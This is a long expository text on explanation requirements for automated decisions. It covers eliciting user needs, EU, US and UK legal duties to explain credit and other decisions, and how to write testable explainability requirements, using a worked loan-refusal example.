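Staff time here includes that of participants and moderators. The survey's figure is too favourable because it omits the hours of everyone who gave up or wrote nothing usable. But its number of distinct needs per person is low partly because people repeat one another more as more of them answer. Even counting repeats, survey respondents mentioned only 2.5 needs each, compared with about 16 for people in interviews.

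The timing of the list in step 5 may also matter. Interviewees who saw it from the start averaged 11.7 distinct needs each. Those who spoke freely first averaged 10.7 before they saw the list and 14.8 afterwards. With nine people in each group, a few talkative interviewees could account for the difference, but asking open questions first takes little effort and lets people raise needs that aren't on the list.

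No method came close to finding all the needs. Of the 133 distinct needs from the interviews, 105 came up in neither the survey nor the focus group. Obaidi, Klünder and colleagues therefore recommend combining interviews with a survey. Sixteen of the 133 needs concerned missing features, and a count doesn't show how important each need is. For a lender, learning from one interview that applicants can't check their own debt ratio would be more useful than collecting dozens of comments about the layout of a letter.

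### Prototypes

Jin and colleagues used paper prototypes. They showed each participant a storyboard of a situation and a purpose and asked what information would help. They waited for the answer before introducing cards that showed sample explanations, in a five-minute tutorial, and checked that the participant understood them. The participant selected and ranked cards for each purpose, gave reasons, and could alter a card or draw a new one. Finally, the researchers asked whether the chosen cards would be enough.

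This procedure revealed misunderstandings as well as preferences. Seven participants found decision trees hard to interpret. Many took a feature attribution to mean that changing an input would change the outcome in real life, which a model's weights can't guarantee. This is a reason for the lender to watch people use a draft letter and ask them what they would do next.

Schmude and colleagues ran interviews in which participants asked the questions. They asked whatever they liked for 15 minutes, then could consult a shortened version of IBM's question bank for another 15. The researcher answered from material prepared using questions from pilot interviews. When he had no answer, he asked why the participant wanted to know. A lender could run similar sessions with a mock refusal letter and an employee who knows the model, to learn what people ask when they get real answers, including their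 follow-up questions.

### Why people's answers can mislead

People who have never been refused a loan have to imagine what they would want to know about a refusal. Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, warn that people who imagine themselves in an unfamiliar situation may answer unreliably, an error called hypothetical bias. This bias is a particular problem early in a project, when nobody has used the software yet. The lender can reduce it by interviewing applicants soon after refusing them and asking what they did with the letter. Where that isn't possible, showing people a prototype with realistic figures is better than giving them a description.

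When people are asked whether they want a suggested explanation, they tend to say yes even if they don't need it, because they don't see the drawbacks. Researchers call this the why-not mentality. Explanations take time to read and can make software harder to use. If the lender asks applicants whether they would like the formula, an attribution, three counterfactuals and a description of the training data, many will want all of it, but few would read the resulting letter.

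To see which explanations people will spend time and attention on, researchers can put explanations everywhere in a system and record which ones people open. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that did this. The lender could do something similar with a paper letter by letting people keep only one of its five pages and seeing which they choose. Researchers have also tried to detect the need for an explanation from bodily signals, but *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) reports that these signals aren't yet reliable enough.

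Records of requests, however, miss needs that people don't know they have. An applicant who has no idea that the lender got her debts wrong won't click on "see the figures we used". To find these needs, Liao and Varshney point to a method in which designers compare users' picture of a system with an accurate one drawn up by experts, and explain whatever the users' picture lacks. If applicants wrongly assume that a person checked their figures against bank statements, the letter should tell them that nobody did, even if no applicant has asked.

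### When needs conflict

The same explanation can help one person and tempt another to misuse it. The head of AI at a bank told Hong and colleagues that loan representatives want to grant more loans, so they look for explanations that show how to turn a refusal into an approval. With the loan model, an officer who learns that three years in the job would have been enough might record two and a half years as three. The applicant can use the same information honestly. The lender could serve both by calculating the counterfactuals only after someone has checked the inputs against documents.

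Sometimes the conflict is over time or attention. A designer of a medical imaging system told Liao and colleagues that adding more explanation made smooth integration harder, and that doctors cared most about not having their workflow disrupted. One compromise is to show a short explanation first and give details on request. But only people who think to ask will see the details, as the example of the applicant with the wrong debt ratio shows. The short explanation should therefore include whatever people need to notice a mistake.

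Other conflicts are harder to resolve through design. Several of the IBM designers had to protect proprietary data, as SAS did in Houston. Someone then has to decide whose need comes first, and it makes sense to compare how each person would be affected if their need weren't met. A loan officer who lacks an attribution may take longer to answer a customer, but an applicant who lacks her own figures may never get a loan she qualifies for. The lender should record the decision and its reasons in the written requirement so that an auditor can question them later.

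### When people want something that doesn't help

People can also want an explanation that doesn't help them. Naveed's participants found explanations in everyday terms more persuasive than highlighted words, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong result does harm. If the fake-review detector doesn't use the cues that people find natural, an explanation based on those cues would also misdescribe how it works.

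A team that gives users only what they ask for can also leave out information that would help them. The IBM designers repeatedly dismissed confidence scores, which indicate how sure a model is of one result, because users couldn't tell what to do with them. Yet according to Liao and Varshney, several experiments found that information about a result's uncertainty was better than an explanation of the result at helping people follow a model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

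This is a reason to ask people about their tasks and questions, which they know best, and to choose the explanation by testing. The refused applicant can say she wants to know whether the lender made a mistake, but she can't tell from three sample letters which one would have led her to notice the wrong debt ratio. To find out, the lender has to put a wrong figure in a mock letter and see how many people spot it.

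## What the law requires an explanation to convey

The law requires a lender to explain some things regardless of what its applicants ask for. Several laws oblige organisations to explain automated decisions, and a project team can treat each one as a ready-made explanation requirement. Most of these laws are fairly precise about who owes an explanation to whom, but vague about what makes it good enough.

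The most general duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask an organisation whether it has made an automated decision about her and get "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars argued for years over whether these words gave anyone a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, a non-binding introductory paragraph. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Goodman and Flaxman (2017) for the view that such a right exists and Wachter and colleagues (2017) for the view that it doesn't. The EU's Court of Justice settled the argument in February 2025, in case C-203/22.

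### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a customer whom the court papers call CK. An automated assessment by a credit agency, now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had found her not creditworthy enough. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". As part of its explanation, it also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

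In 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken Article 15(1)(h). The agency gave CK nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that it had already done enough. CK took the matter to the Vienna Administrative Court. That court had to work out exactly what the agency must hand over, and it appointed an expert, who listed four items as the minimum:

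- the personal data about CK that went into the calculation, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data get the same value.

The last item matters when an agency gives, for example, everyone aged 30 to 39 the same number of points. The loan model has no such intervals, so its list would consist of the three inputs (40, 45 and 2), the formula, and the amount each input contributed (2, −3.6 and 0.4). Anyone who can do the arithmetic can use these to recompute the refused applicant's score of −0.2.

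The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that the four items were accurate. To allow this, the agency would have to provide a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after it calculated hers.

### Why the formula wasn't enough

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what makes information "meaningful". The judges compared translations of the GDPR and found that the Dutch word means useful, the Romanian one relevant and the Polish one important, while the English and German words can also imply that the information is easy to understand. They decided that these meanings complement one another.

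Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where it permits them because of a contract or the person's consent, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. She can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons, so the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The organisation has to describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used.

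Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An organisation can't use the complexity of its processing as an excuse. But the Court didn't forbid including the formula, so a lender could attach it to a plain explanation, which would suit both the applicant and her adviser.

The Court suggested that a national court might find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data about her would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and the letter telling the refused applicant that an income of 44, a debt ratio of 42.5% or 3 years in the job would have been enough seems to fit the Court's suggestion well. But the Court offered this only as a possibility for automated evaluations like CK's, and didn't approve counterfactuals in general.

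### What the person can't check

A letter of this kind can expose wrong data. If a clerk typed 45% for an applicant whose debt ratio was really 40%, she reads that 42.5% would have been enough, knows that hers is lower, and can see that something has gone wrong. In the loan model, when only one input is wrong, correcting it turns a refusal into an approval exactly when the true figure reaches the value in the letter. If two inputs are slightly wrong, the letter may not help. An applicant whose true figures are an income of 42 and a debt ratio of 43.75% should have got the loan, but neither figure reaches the value in the letter.

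The letter can't prove that its figures accurately reflect the model. The Vienna court worried that an organisation could send people a false explanation if they had no means of checking it, and CK had good grounds to think she had received one. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, the opening words of Article 15(1) entitle her to see the data the agency holds about her and check that they are correct. She can also get the credit profile that the operator relied on, if the agency withheld it, and an explanation of why it differed from the score in her letter. But the Court did not entitle her to everything she would need to recompute the score.

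How much this matters depends on the model. The refused loan applicant's letter shows that 4 thousand euros of income, 2.5 points of debt ratio and 1 year in the job each make up the same shortfall. If she knows that the model just adds up weighted inputs, she can work out the lender's whole approval rule:

(income − 40) / 4 + (45 − debt ratio) / 2.5 + (years in job − 2) ≥ 1

An adviser who has seen two such letters can test whether they came from the same rule. Suppose another refused applicant has an income of 30, a debt ratio of 40% and 3 years in the job. The left-hand side comes to −2.5 + 2 + 1 = 0.5, which is 0.5 short, so her letter should give 32 as the income that would have been enough. If it gives 35, at least one of the letters is wrong or the lender has treated the two women differently. With a neural network, the adviser can't work out such a rule from a few letters, so the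 applicant has to trust her counterfactuals.

### Trade secrets

The lender may object that its approval rule is a trade secret. Dun & Bradstreet Austria made this argument, and Austrian law supported it by generally denying people access to their data where that would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. An organisation that considers the information secret, or thinks disclosing it would expose other people's data, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

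Someone outside the organisation can therefore examine the formula, even if the person it concerns can't. In Houston, a procedure like the Court's would at least have put SAS's code in front of a judge. However, the procedure helps only people who complain, and only if the authority has staff who can tell whether a formula produced a score. Metikoš (2025) titled a blog post about the judgment "A Pyrrhic Victory for the Contestation of AI". Still, the judgment has had some practical effect. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that an Austrian court applied it on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

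### Who made the decision

The credit agency had to provide CK's explanation, even though the phone operator had turned her down. The Court of Justice had already held, in a December 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say it had made no decision, and the company could say it didn't know how the score was calculated.

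However, the duty covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing. If a loan officer seriously considers each application and sometimes departs from the score, the applicant may have no claim under Article 15(1)(h). Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require the human involvement to be more than "a token review", so approving whatever the model recommends doesn't count as human involvement.

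In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the largest recent fine in this area. The case centred on whether humans were involved in Uber's decisions about drivers. It began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority, the Dutch authority found that no human had taken part when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings. Uber disputes this. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company said it had never automated permanent removals and that in 2021 only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings.

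The fine against Uber sets no standard for what a suspended driver should learn about the reasons for the suspension. Its legal basis was Articles 13 and 22 of the GDPR, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority did not base it on Article 15, the article at issue in CK's case. Article 13 concerns what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data, and Paganini (2026), in *When the Algorithm Fires You*, describes Uber's failure as not properly informing drivers that some decisions were automated. The decision therefore shows that letting software suspend people without telling them the decision is automated can be very expensive.

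The same authority is trying to set that standard separately. Its draft guidelines of April 2026 cover the content, timing and presentation of explanations, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). The authority planned to publish a final version later that year.

### Consumer credit

The lender in the loan example now also has a more specific duty under Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which has applied since 20 November 2026 through the national laws that implement it. Article 18(8) covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision.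 She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

The directive has thus closed the gap about human involvement for consumer loans, but it is no clearer about what an explanation must contain. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) lists what a lender might offer as the "logic": the fact that it used AI, where the model fits in its procedure, the data that went in, how each input affects decisions in general or affected this one, or the full formula. Because the directive's wording closely resembles the GDPR's, courts will probably read it in the light of CK's case. That reading would rule out giving only the formula, and very likely also giving only the fact that AI was used.

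### Two duties in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates "high-risk" systems most heavily. Its Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including hiring, creditworthiness and public benefits. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to supply instructions and to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. If the lender bought its model from a software company, Article 13 would require the company to explain the model to the lender. It would not require anyone to explain the result to the applicant, but the lender can hardly do so if the company hasn't explained the model.

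Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision require the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider these harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output. For example, a job applicant could use it if a recruiter had read her file but followed the system's ranking.

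Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the credit directive takes precedence. This seems right for consumer loans. Article 86 should matter more in hiring and public benefits, where people often make the final decision and no equivalent of the credit directive exists.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

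In July 2026, the EU postponed most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems because the technical standards for them were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the regulation changed neither its wording nor its date. It therefore began to apply on 2 August 2026, which is still the Act's general starting date under the amended *Article 113*.

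People may not be able to use the Article 86 right until December 2027. It covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6, which makes such systems high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer can therefore argue that no system in Annex III is legally high-risk until that date. An affected person can reply that the annex already lists the systems, and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The deployer's argument looks stronger, because the annex alone can't settle which systems are high-risk. Article 6 exempts some listed systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task.

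The regulation also limits the right after that date. Apart from its outright bans, the Act applies to operators of systems already on the market or in service by then only if the design later changes significantly (Article 111(2)). If an employer began in 2025 to use a system that ranks job applicants, and the supplier never redesigns it, the employer could, on this wording, turn down an Article 86 request in 2029. Cooley, a law firm, notes that the exemption applies by type and model, so another employer could buy the same unchanged system in 2028 and be exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

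Article 86 formally applies, but relying on it before December 2027 carries considerable risk. A person refused by a fully automated system would do better to ask for an explanation under the GDPR.

### Principal reasons in the United States

American law is more concrete, at least for credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor that refuses an application must either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't simply cite its internal policies or say that she didn't reach a qualifying score. The duty is the same whether a model or a loan officer made the decision.

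The official commentary on the regulation describes how to select the reasons. A creditor can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the passing mark, and report the factors where she fell furthest short. In the loan model, the refused applicant is below the general average by 0.8 points on debt ratio, 0.6 on years in the job and 0.5 on income, so the lender could report all three. The second method can give a different result. If applicants who only just passed have an average income of 38, a debt ratio of 40% and 1.5 years in the job, she is 0.1 points better than them on income and on years in the job, and 0.4 worse on debt ratio, so the lender would report only her debt ratio.

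Both letters would be lawful and true to the model, but an applicant who received the longer one might spend years building up a work record that was already good enough. Neither letter would have to tell her that the lender had used a figure of 45%, or how much lower that figure needed to be. An auditor can easily test compliance with the American rule by recomputing the points and checking whether the letter lists the right factors, but a letter that passes could still fail to reveal the clerk's mistake.

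According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, this duty is still in force. On 12 May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew circulars on how the duty applies to complex algorithms, but this didn't change the regulation. Colorado's AI law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The United Kingdom

Britain inherited the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since loosened the restriction on automated decisions. Rijo reports that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the British version on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C requires these safeguards to give people information about such decisions, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. "Information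 about" a decision is looser than "principal reasons", and a British court wouldn't have to follow the Court of Justice in reading a right to an explanation into it.

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | When | What the explanation must convey | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation responsible for the decision, to the person | On request, for serious and solely automated decisions | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the consequences | Applies |
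| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | Lender, to the consumer | On request, if the credit assessment involves automated processing | Logic, risks, significance and effect on the decision | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider, to the deployer | On supplying a high-risk system | What the deployer needs to interpret and use the output | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
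| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer, to the affected person | On request, after a harmful decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect |
| US Regulation B | Creditor, to the applicant | After a refusal, in the notice or on request | Specific principal reasons | Applies |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Organisation responsible for the decision, to the person | For significant and solely automated decisions | Information about the decision | Applies since 5 February 2026 |

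### What legal experts made of real explanations

A developer subject to these duties may wonder whether the output of a standard explanation method would satisfy a lawyer. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) put this question to legal experts. The researchers invented a bank that used an opaque model to decide on a credit application, and they produced several explanations of the decision, including feature attributions from SHAP, a widely used method, and examples of similar applicants who got a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six follow-up interviews.

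The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. Their views on legality were mixed, and State and colleagues couldn't name any method that complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help the applicant exercise her rights, which is also the test the Court of Justice adopted shortly afterwards. The researchers hand-picked the few participants, so the study can't establish how lawyers in general would judge SHAP. But specialists in law and AI struggled with these explanations, so a lender should be wary of sending them to applicants unaltered.

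*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well they provide the technical properties that the AI Act's explanation duties call for. A legal expert on the research team grouped the duties by whom they address and what they require someone to explain. The team then translated each duty into properties, such as how faithful, robust and simple an explanation has to be, and marked each property as mandatory, desirable or unspecified. This is a sensible way to rule out unsuitable methods early, but the ranking can't show that a particular explanation is clear to the person who receives it, and most of the laws require that clarity.

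Academic work on the subject may not yet help developers much. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the literature meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so.

### Explaining or justifying

Górski goes further and argues that technical explanations are the wrong thing to offer consumers. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender formally complies but the applicant learns nothing she can use. In earlier studies that he cites, including his own, lawyers didn't know how to interpret highlighted text or other standard outputs. A model's general weights can also mislead. Income may carry half the weight overall, even when a particular applicant is refused because of her credit history.

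Górski thinks lenders should justify their decisions as judges do, by setting out the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that leads from them to the result. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply report that the expert has decided the case, and Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit score to the same standard. The refused applicant would learn which facts the lender considered, why it regards debt ratio as relevant and how these led to the refusal. This is close to Vredenburgh's normative explanation. The data protection authorities' guidelines similarly recommend explaining why each category of data is relevant.

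Górski is right that weights and formulas alone won't help most applicants. But he separates how someone reached a decision from how they justify it, which is risky when a company writes the justification. A lender could refuse an applicant because of her postcode and then give a plausible justification based on her debts. A judge's reasons are open to appeal, and other lawyers can check them against the case file, but the applicant has only the lender's letter. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so a justification that ignores what the model computed wouldn't be enough.

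The lender therefore needs the technical explanation even if the applicant never sees it. Before telling her that her debts were too high, the lender has to confirm that her debt ratio lowered her score, that a ratio of 42.5% would have been low enough, and that her documents showed 45%. If it keeps a record of these checks, it can also show that record to an authority that asks whether the letter was true.

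## Writing an explanation requirement that can be tested

Laws that require "meaningful" or "clear" explanations leave the lender to work out what its developers should build. Suppose its specification contains the sentence "The loan system shall be interpretable." A statistician who can read the formula could report that the system passes, while a refused applicant who can't could report that it fails. Both would be right, because the sentence doesn't specify a user, a task or a pass mark. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) concludes that no system is explainable in itself, "but only with respect to certain aspects and to certain groups".

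### Explainability as a non-functional requirement

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out, writing down and checking what a software system has to do. Its practitioners distinguish functional requirements, such as "calculate the probability of repayment", from non-functional ones, which concern qualities such as speed, security and ease of use. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) analysed explainability as one of these qualities, using an imagined hiring system as their example. They hoped their analysis would eventually lead to a standard procedure for certifying explainability.

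*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) sets out the definition that Köhl's team proposed. Under this definition, an explanation of X makes any representative of a target group G understand X with respect to an aspect Y in a context C. A system is explainable if it has a means M of producing such an explanation. In the loan example, X could be the refusal, G the refused applicants, Y the figures the lender used, M the program that writes the letters, and C the applicant's home, where she keeps her payslips. The same letter might explain nothing if Y were instead the lender's reasons for considering debt.

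Chazette and Schneider (2020), in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, give three reasons why non-functional requirements are hard to write. People disagree about whether a system has the required quality, their judgement depends on the situation, and improving one quality can help or harm another. They also asked 107 people in Brazil and Germany about explanations in everyday software. In 47 of 231 remarks about advantages, respondents said that explanations make a system easier to understand. But in 24 of 177 remarks about disadvantages, they said that explanations could make it harder to understand, and in 48 they said that explanations could contain unnecessary information. The respondents were mostly comfortable with technology and were thinking of products such as navigation apps, but the lender still shouldn't assume that requiring more explanation will produce a better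 letter.

### The parts of a requirement

A tester needs to know what to look for, when and in whose hands. For a refused applicant who wants to find out whether the lender has a wrong figure about her, the parts of a requirement could be these:

| Part | Question for the writer | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Who needs the explanation? | A refused applicant with no training in finance or statistics |
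| Trigger | When does she get it? | Whenever the lender refuses an application, even if she doesn't ask |
| Content | What does it contain? | The figures about her that the model used |
| Form | How does she get it? | A letter with the figures on the first page |
| Level of detail | How finely does it break things down? | One line per input, in units she can find on her own papers |
| Acceptance criterion | How does a tester decide whether it works? | Enough people find a wrong figure that the tester has planted |

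Teams can fill in most of these parts and still leave out the last. Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context*, designed a sentence template with blanks for the person addressed, the aspect to explain, the source of the explanation and the context. They tried it on software that uses sensors to recognise the stage of a surgical operation. One requirement originally called for "meaningful error messages". In the revised version, a surgeon gets a visual explanation of the error on a screen, "in an intuitive and understandable framework".

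The revision is better because a developer now knows who will read the message and where. But the template has no blank for an acceptance criterion, so a tester still cannot decide whether the screen is intuitive. The expert who applied the template to the project's other requirements found it clear and useful, but that does not show whether surgeons would understand the results.

### Ten properties of a well-written requirement

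In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, published in June 2026, Obaidi and colleagues looked for the properties that make an explanation requirement well written. They screened 70 papers, drew on eight of them and interviewed three developers. They then asked 20 people with practical experience of requirements to rate 21 candidate properties and pick the five most important. The resulting guideline has ten properties, each with an instruction for the writer. The right-hand column gives example faults from the loan case.

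| Property | Instruction | Fault in a draft loan requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unambiguity | Use precise, measurable terms | "The lender replies promptly" |
| Clarity | Write short, active sentences | "A letter is to be sent", with no sender |
| Understandability | Use plain language and consistent terms | "Logit" in one line and "score" in the next |
| Verifiability | Give criteria that someone can measure | "A user-friendly letter" |
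| Readability | Keep the wording simple | One sentence with four exceptions |
| Structuredness | Follow a template | A paragraph copied from the minutes of a meeting |
| Singularity | Cover one aspect per requirement | "List the figures and describe the appeal procedure" |
| Objectivity | Use checkable facts, without value judgements | "A good explanation" |
| Terminological clarity | Define terms and expand abbreviations | "Debt ratio", without saying which debts count |
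| Completeness | State the actor, trigger, behaviour and outcome | "The figures shall be available" |

Some of these overlap. A requirement that follows the instructions for clarity will usually be readable too. Completeness and singularity tend to conflict, because a sentence that covers every condition often covers more than one thing. Writers usually resolve this by splitting the sentence into several requirements.

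Obaidi and colleagues left correctness off the list because nobody can judge it from a requirement's text alone, although the people surveyed often put it in their top five. A requirement is correct if it states what its users need. For example, the requirement "Whenever the lender refuses an application, it shall print the model's version number on the letter in 12-point type" has all ten properties but does nothing to help an applicant find a wrong debt ratio. Only the applicants, or someone who has studied what they need, can tell the lender that it has specified the wrong thing.

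### Two tests of the guideline, and a failure

The team built the ten properties into a tool based on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The tool drafts a requirement from a user's complaint, scores it from 1 to 4 on each property and suggests changes. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool, working from mobile app reviews. The average time per requirement fell from 1 minute 51 seconds by hand to 1 minute 25 seconds with the tool, or by 23.5%, but practice may account for some of the reduction because everyone worked by hand first.

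Eighteen software developers then compared the two versions of each requirement, and their judgments showed no significant difference in quality. Asked which version would help them more to build the feature, they chose the handwritten one 107 times and the tool's 124 times, with 93 ties. The writers had the guideline in both conditions, so the study compares two ways of applying it and doesn't show whether people who follow it write better requirements than people who have never seen it.

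One requirement the tool wrote for a mathematics app got the lowest rating for helpfulness to developers. It called for explanations that would make the app's interface "easier to understand" and suggested tooltips, an introduction for new users, clearer error messages and reasons for the permissions the app requests. It didn't specify which part of the interface confused people, when an explanation should appear or how to test it. A newer language model would probably write a tidier sentence, but if the review didn't include what had confused the reviewer, someone would still have to ask them.

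Experienced engineers also struggle with these requirements. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) observed eight practitioners, most of them engineers, at the vehicle manufacturer Daimler Truck as they collected, wrote and checked explanation requirements for a driver-assistance feature. The practitioners thought aloud and used three established techniques for each step. They disagreed from the start about what an explanation was, and in brainstorming sessions they drifted towards familiar topics such as performance and safety. When they wrote in structured sentences, they mixed explainability with fairness and transparency and weren't sure how to make any of it measurable. Their diagrams of how people use the system included no acceptance criteria. These are early findings from one company, but they suggest that a template alone won't help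 a team that hasn't agreed on what it wants to explain.

### What a given type of model can supply

Before the lender promises any content, it should check that its model can provide it. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, propose three dimensions for comparing what users need with what a type of model can supply. (The paper cites nothing later than 2018, so its account of neural networks is dated.)

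- *Source* is where the information comes from. An "introspective" explanation comes from the process that made the decision, in terms that keep their meaning for a person. A "post-hoc rationalisation" comes from something that observes the model from outside.
- *Depth* is how far back the explanation goes. It can cover how the model used its inputs, or also how the training data led to the model.
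- *Scope* is whether the explanation justifies particular decisions or teaches someone how the model behaves more generally.

Sheh and Monteath also separate knowing which inputs a model used from knowing how it used them. "Your debt ratio mattered most" only identifies an input. "With your other figures unchanged, we would have refused any debt ratio above 42.5%" tells the applicant how the lender used the figure. To explain why the weight is −0.08, the lender would have to describe the repayment records of past borrowers.

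Decision trees can provide every combination of source, depth and scope, but only if the tree suits the problem. For applicants with two years in the job, the loan formula approves anyone whose debt ratio is at most 17.5 + 0.625 × income. An ordinary decision tree splits on one input at a time, so it can only approximate this sloping line in steps, using many if-then rules. Sheh and Monteath use a similar line as their example and consider the resulting rules to be as uninformative to a person as a neural network's weights. Neural networks lend themselves more readily to post-hoc justifications that identify the important inputs, although some methods also use information from inside the network.

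The refused applicant who wants to find a wrong entry only needs to see the figures the lender fed into the model, so the lender could meet her need even with a neural network. If it also promised counterfactuals, it could calculate them exactly from the loan formula, but if it used a network it would have to search for them.

Sheh and Monteath accept a plausible explanation in place of the true one in some cases, such as when a service robot has surprised its owner. A lender can't do the same, because European law requires it to explain the procedure it actually applied. Sheh and Monteath likewise call for introspective explanations that go back to the training data for legal compliance and investigations of failures.

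### Three drafts of the loan requirement

The lender wants a refused applicant to be able to notice a wrong entry in her record. A bad requirement would be:

> The system shall give refused applicants a clear and meaningful explanation.

The adjectives come straight from the AI Act, and the lender could claim that almost any letter satisfies them. A better version is:

> Whenever the lender refuses a loan application, it shall send the applicant a letter stating her income, debt ratio and years in her current job.

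A tester can check this, but a letter could pass and still hide the clerk's mistake. Suppose someone corrects the debt ratio in the customer record from 45% to 40% after the model has run. If the letter program reads the record when it prints, the applicant sees the right figure and never learns that the lender refused her because of the wrong one. She may also not know her debt ratio, but she can compare an amount in euros with her bank statements. With an income of 40,000 euros a year, a ratio of 45% means repayments of 1,500 euros a month, whereas she pays about 1,330.

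The testable version has two parts, since the letter could contain the right figures and people could still overlook the error.

> L1. When the lender refuses a loan application, it shall state in the refusal letter the income, debt ratio and years in the job that the model used, and shall also give the debt ratio in euros per month. *Acceptance criterion:* In 200 test refusals, including 50 in which a tester changes the customer record after the model has run, every figure in the letter matches the input stored with the score.

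> L2. A refused applicant shall be able to use her own papers to find a wrong figure in the letter.
>
> *Acceptance criterion:* Testers give adults without financial training a mock letter, payslips, bank statements and job records, and ask only what they would do next. Within ten minutes, at least 80% of those whose letter contains one wrong figure point it out. At most 5% of those whose letter is correct report an error.

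The test asks "What would you do next?" because people who know they are looking for a mistake will find it more easily than someone who has just opened a refusal letter at home. The 5% limit keeps the lender from passing with a letter so alarming that people question every figure in it.

The lender has to choose these percentages and defend them. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people a year and 2% of the letters contain a wrong figure. If real applicants just met the criterion, 160 of the 200 people affected would notice the error and 40 wouldn't. Another 490 people would query figures that were right, so staff would have 650 queries to deal with. If the lender thinks 40 missed errors is too many, it can raise the pass mark or make fewer errors. Before the test, the lender should also work out how many participants it needs for a result of 80% to be statistically reliable.

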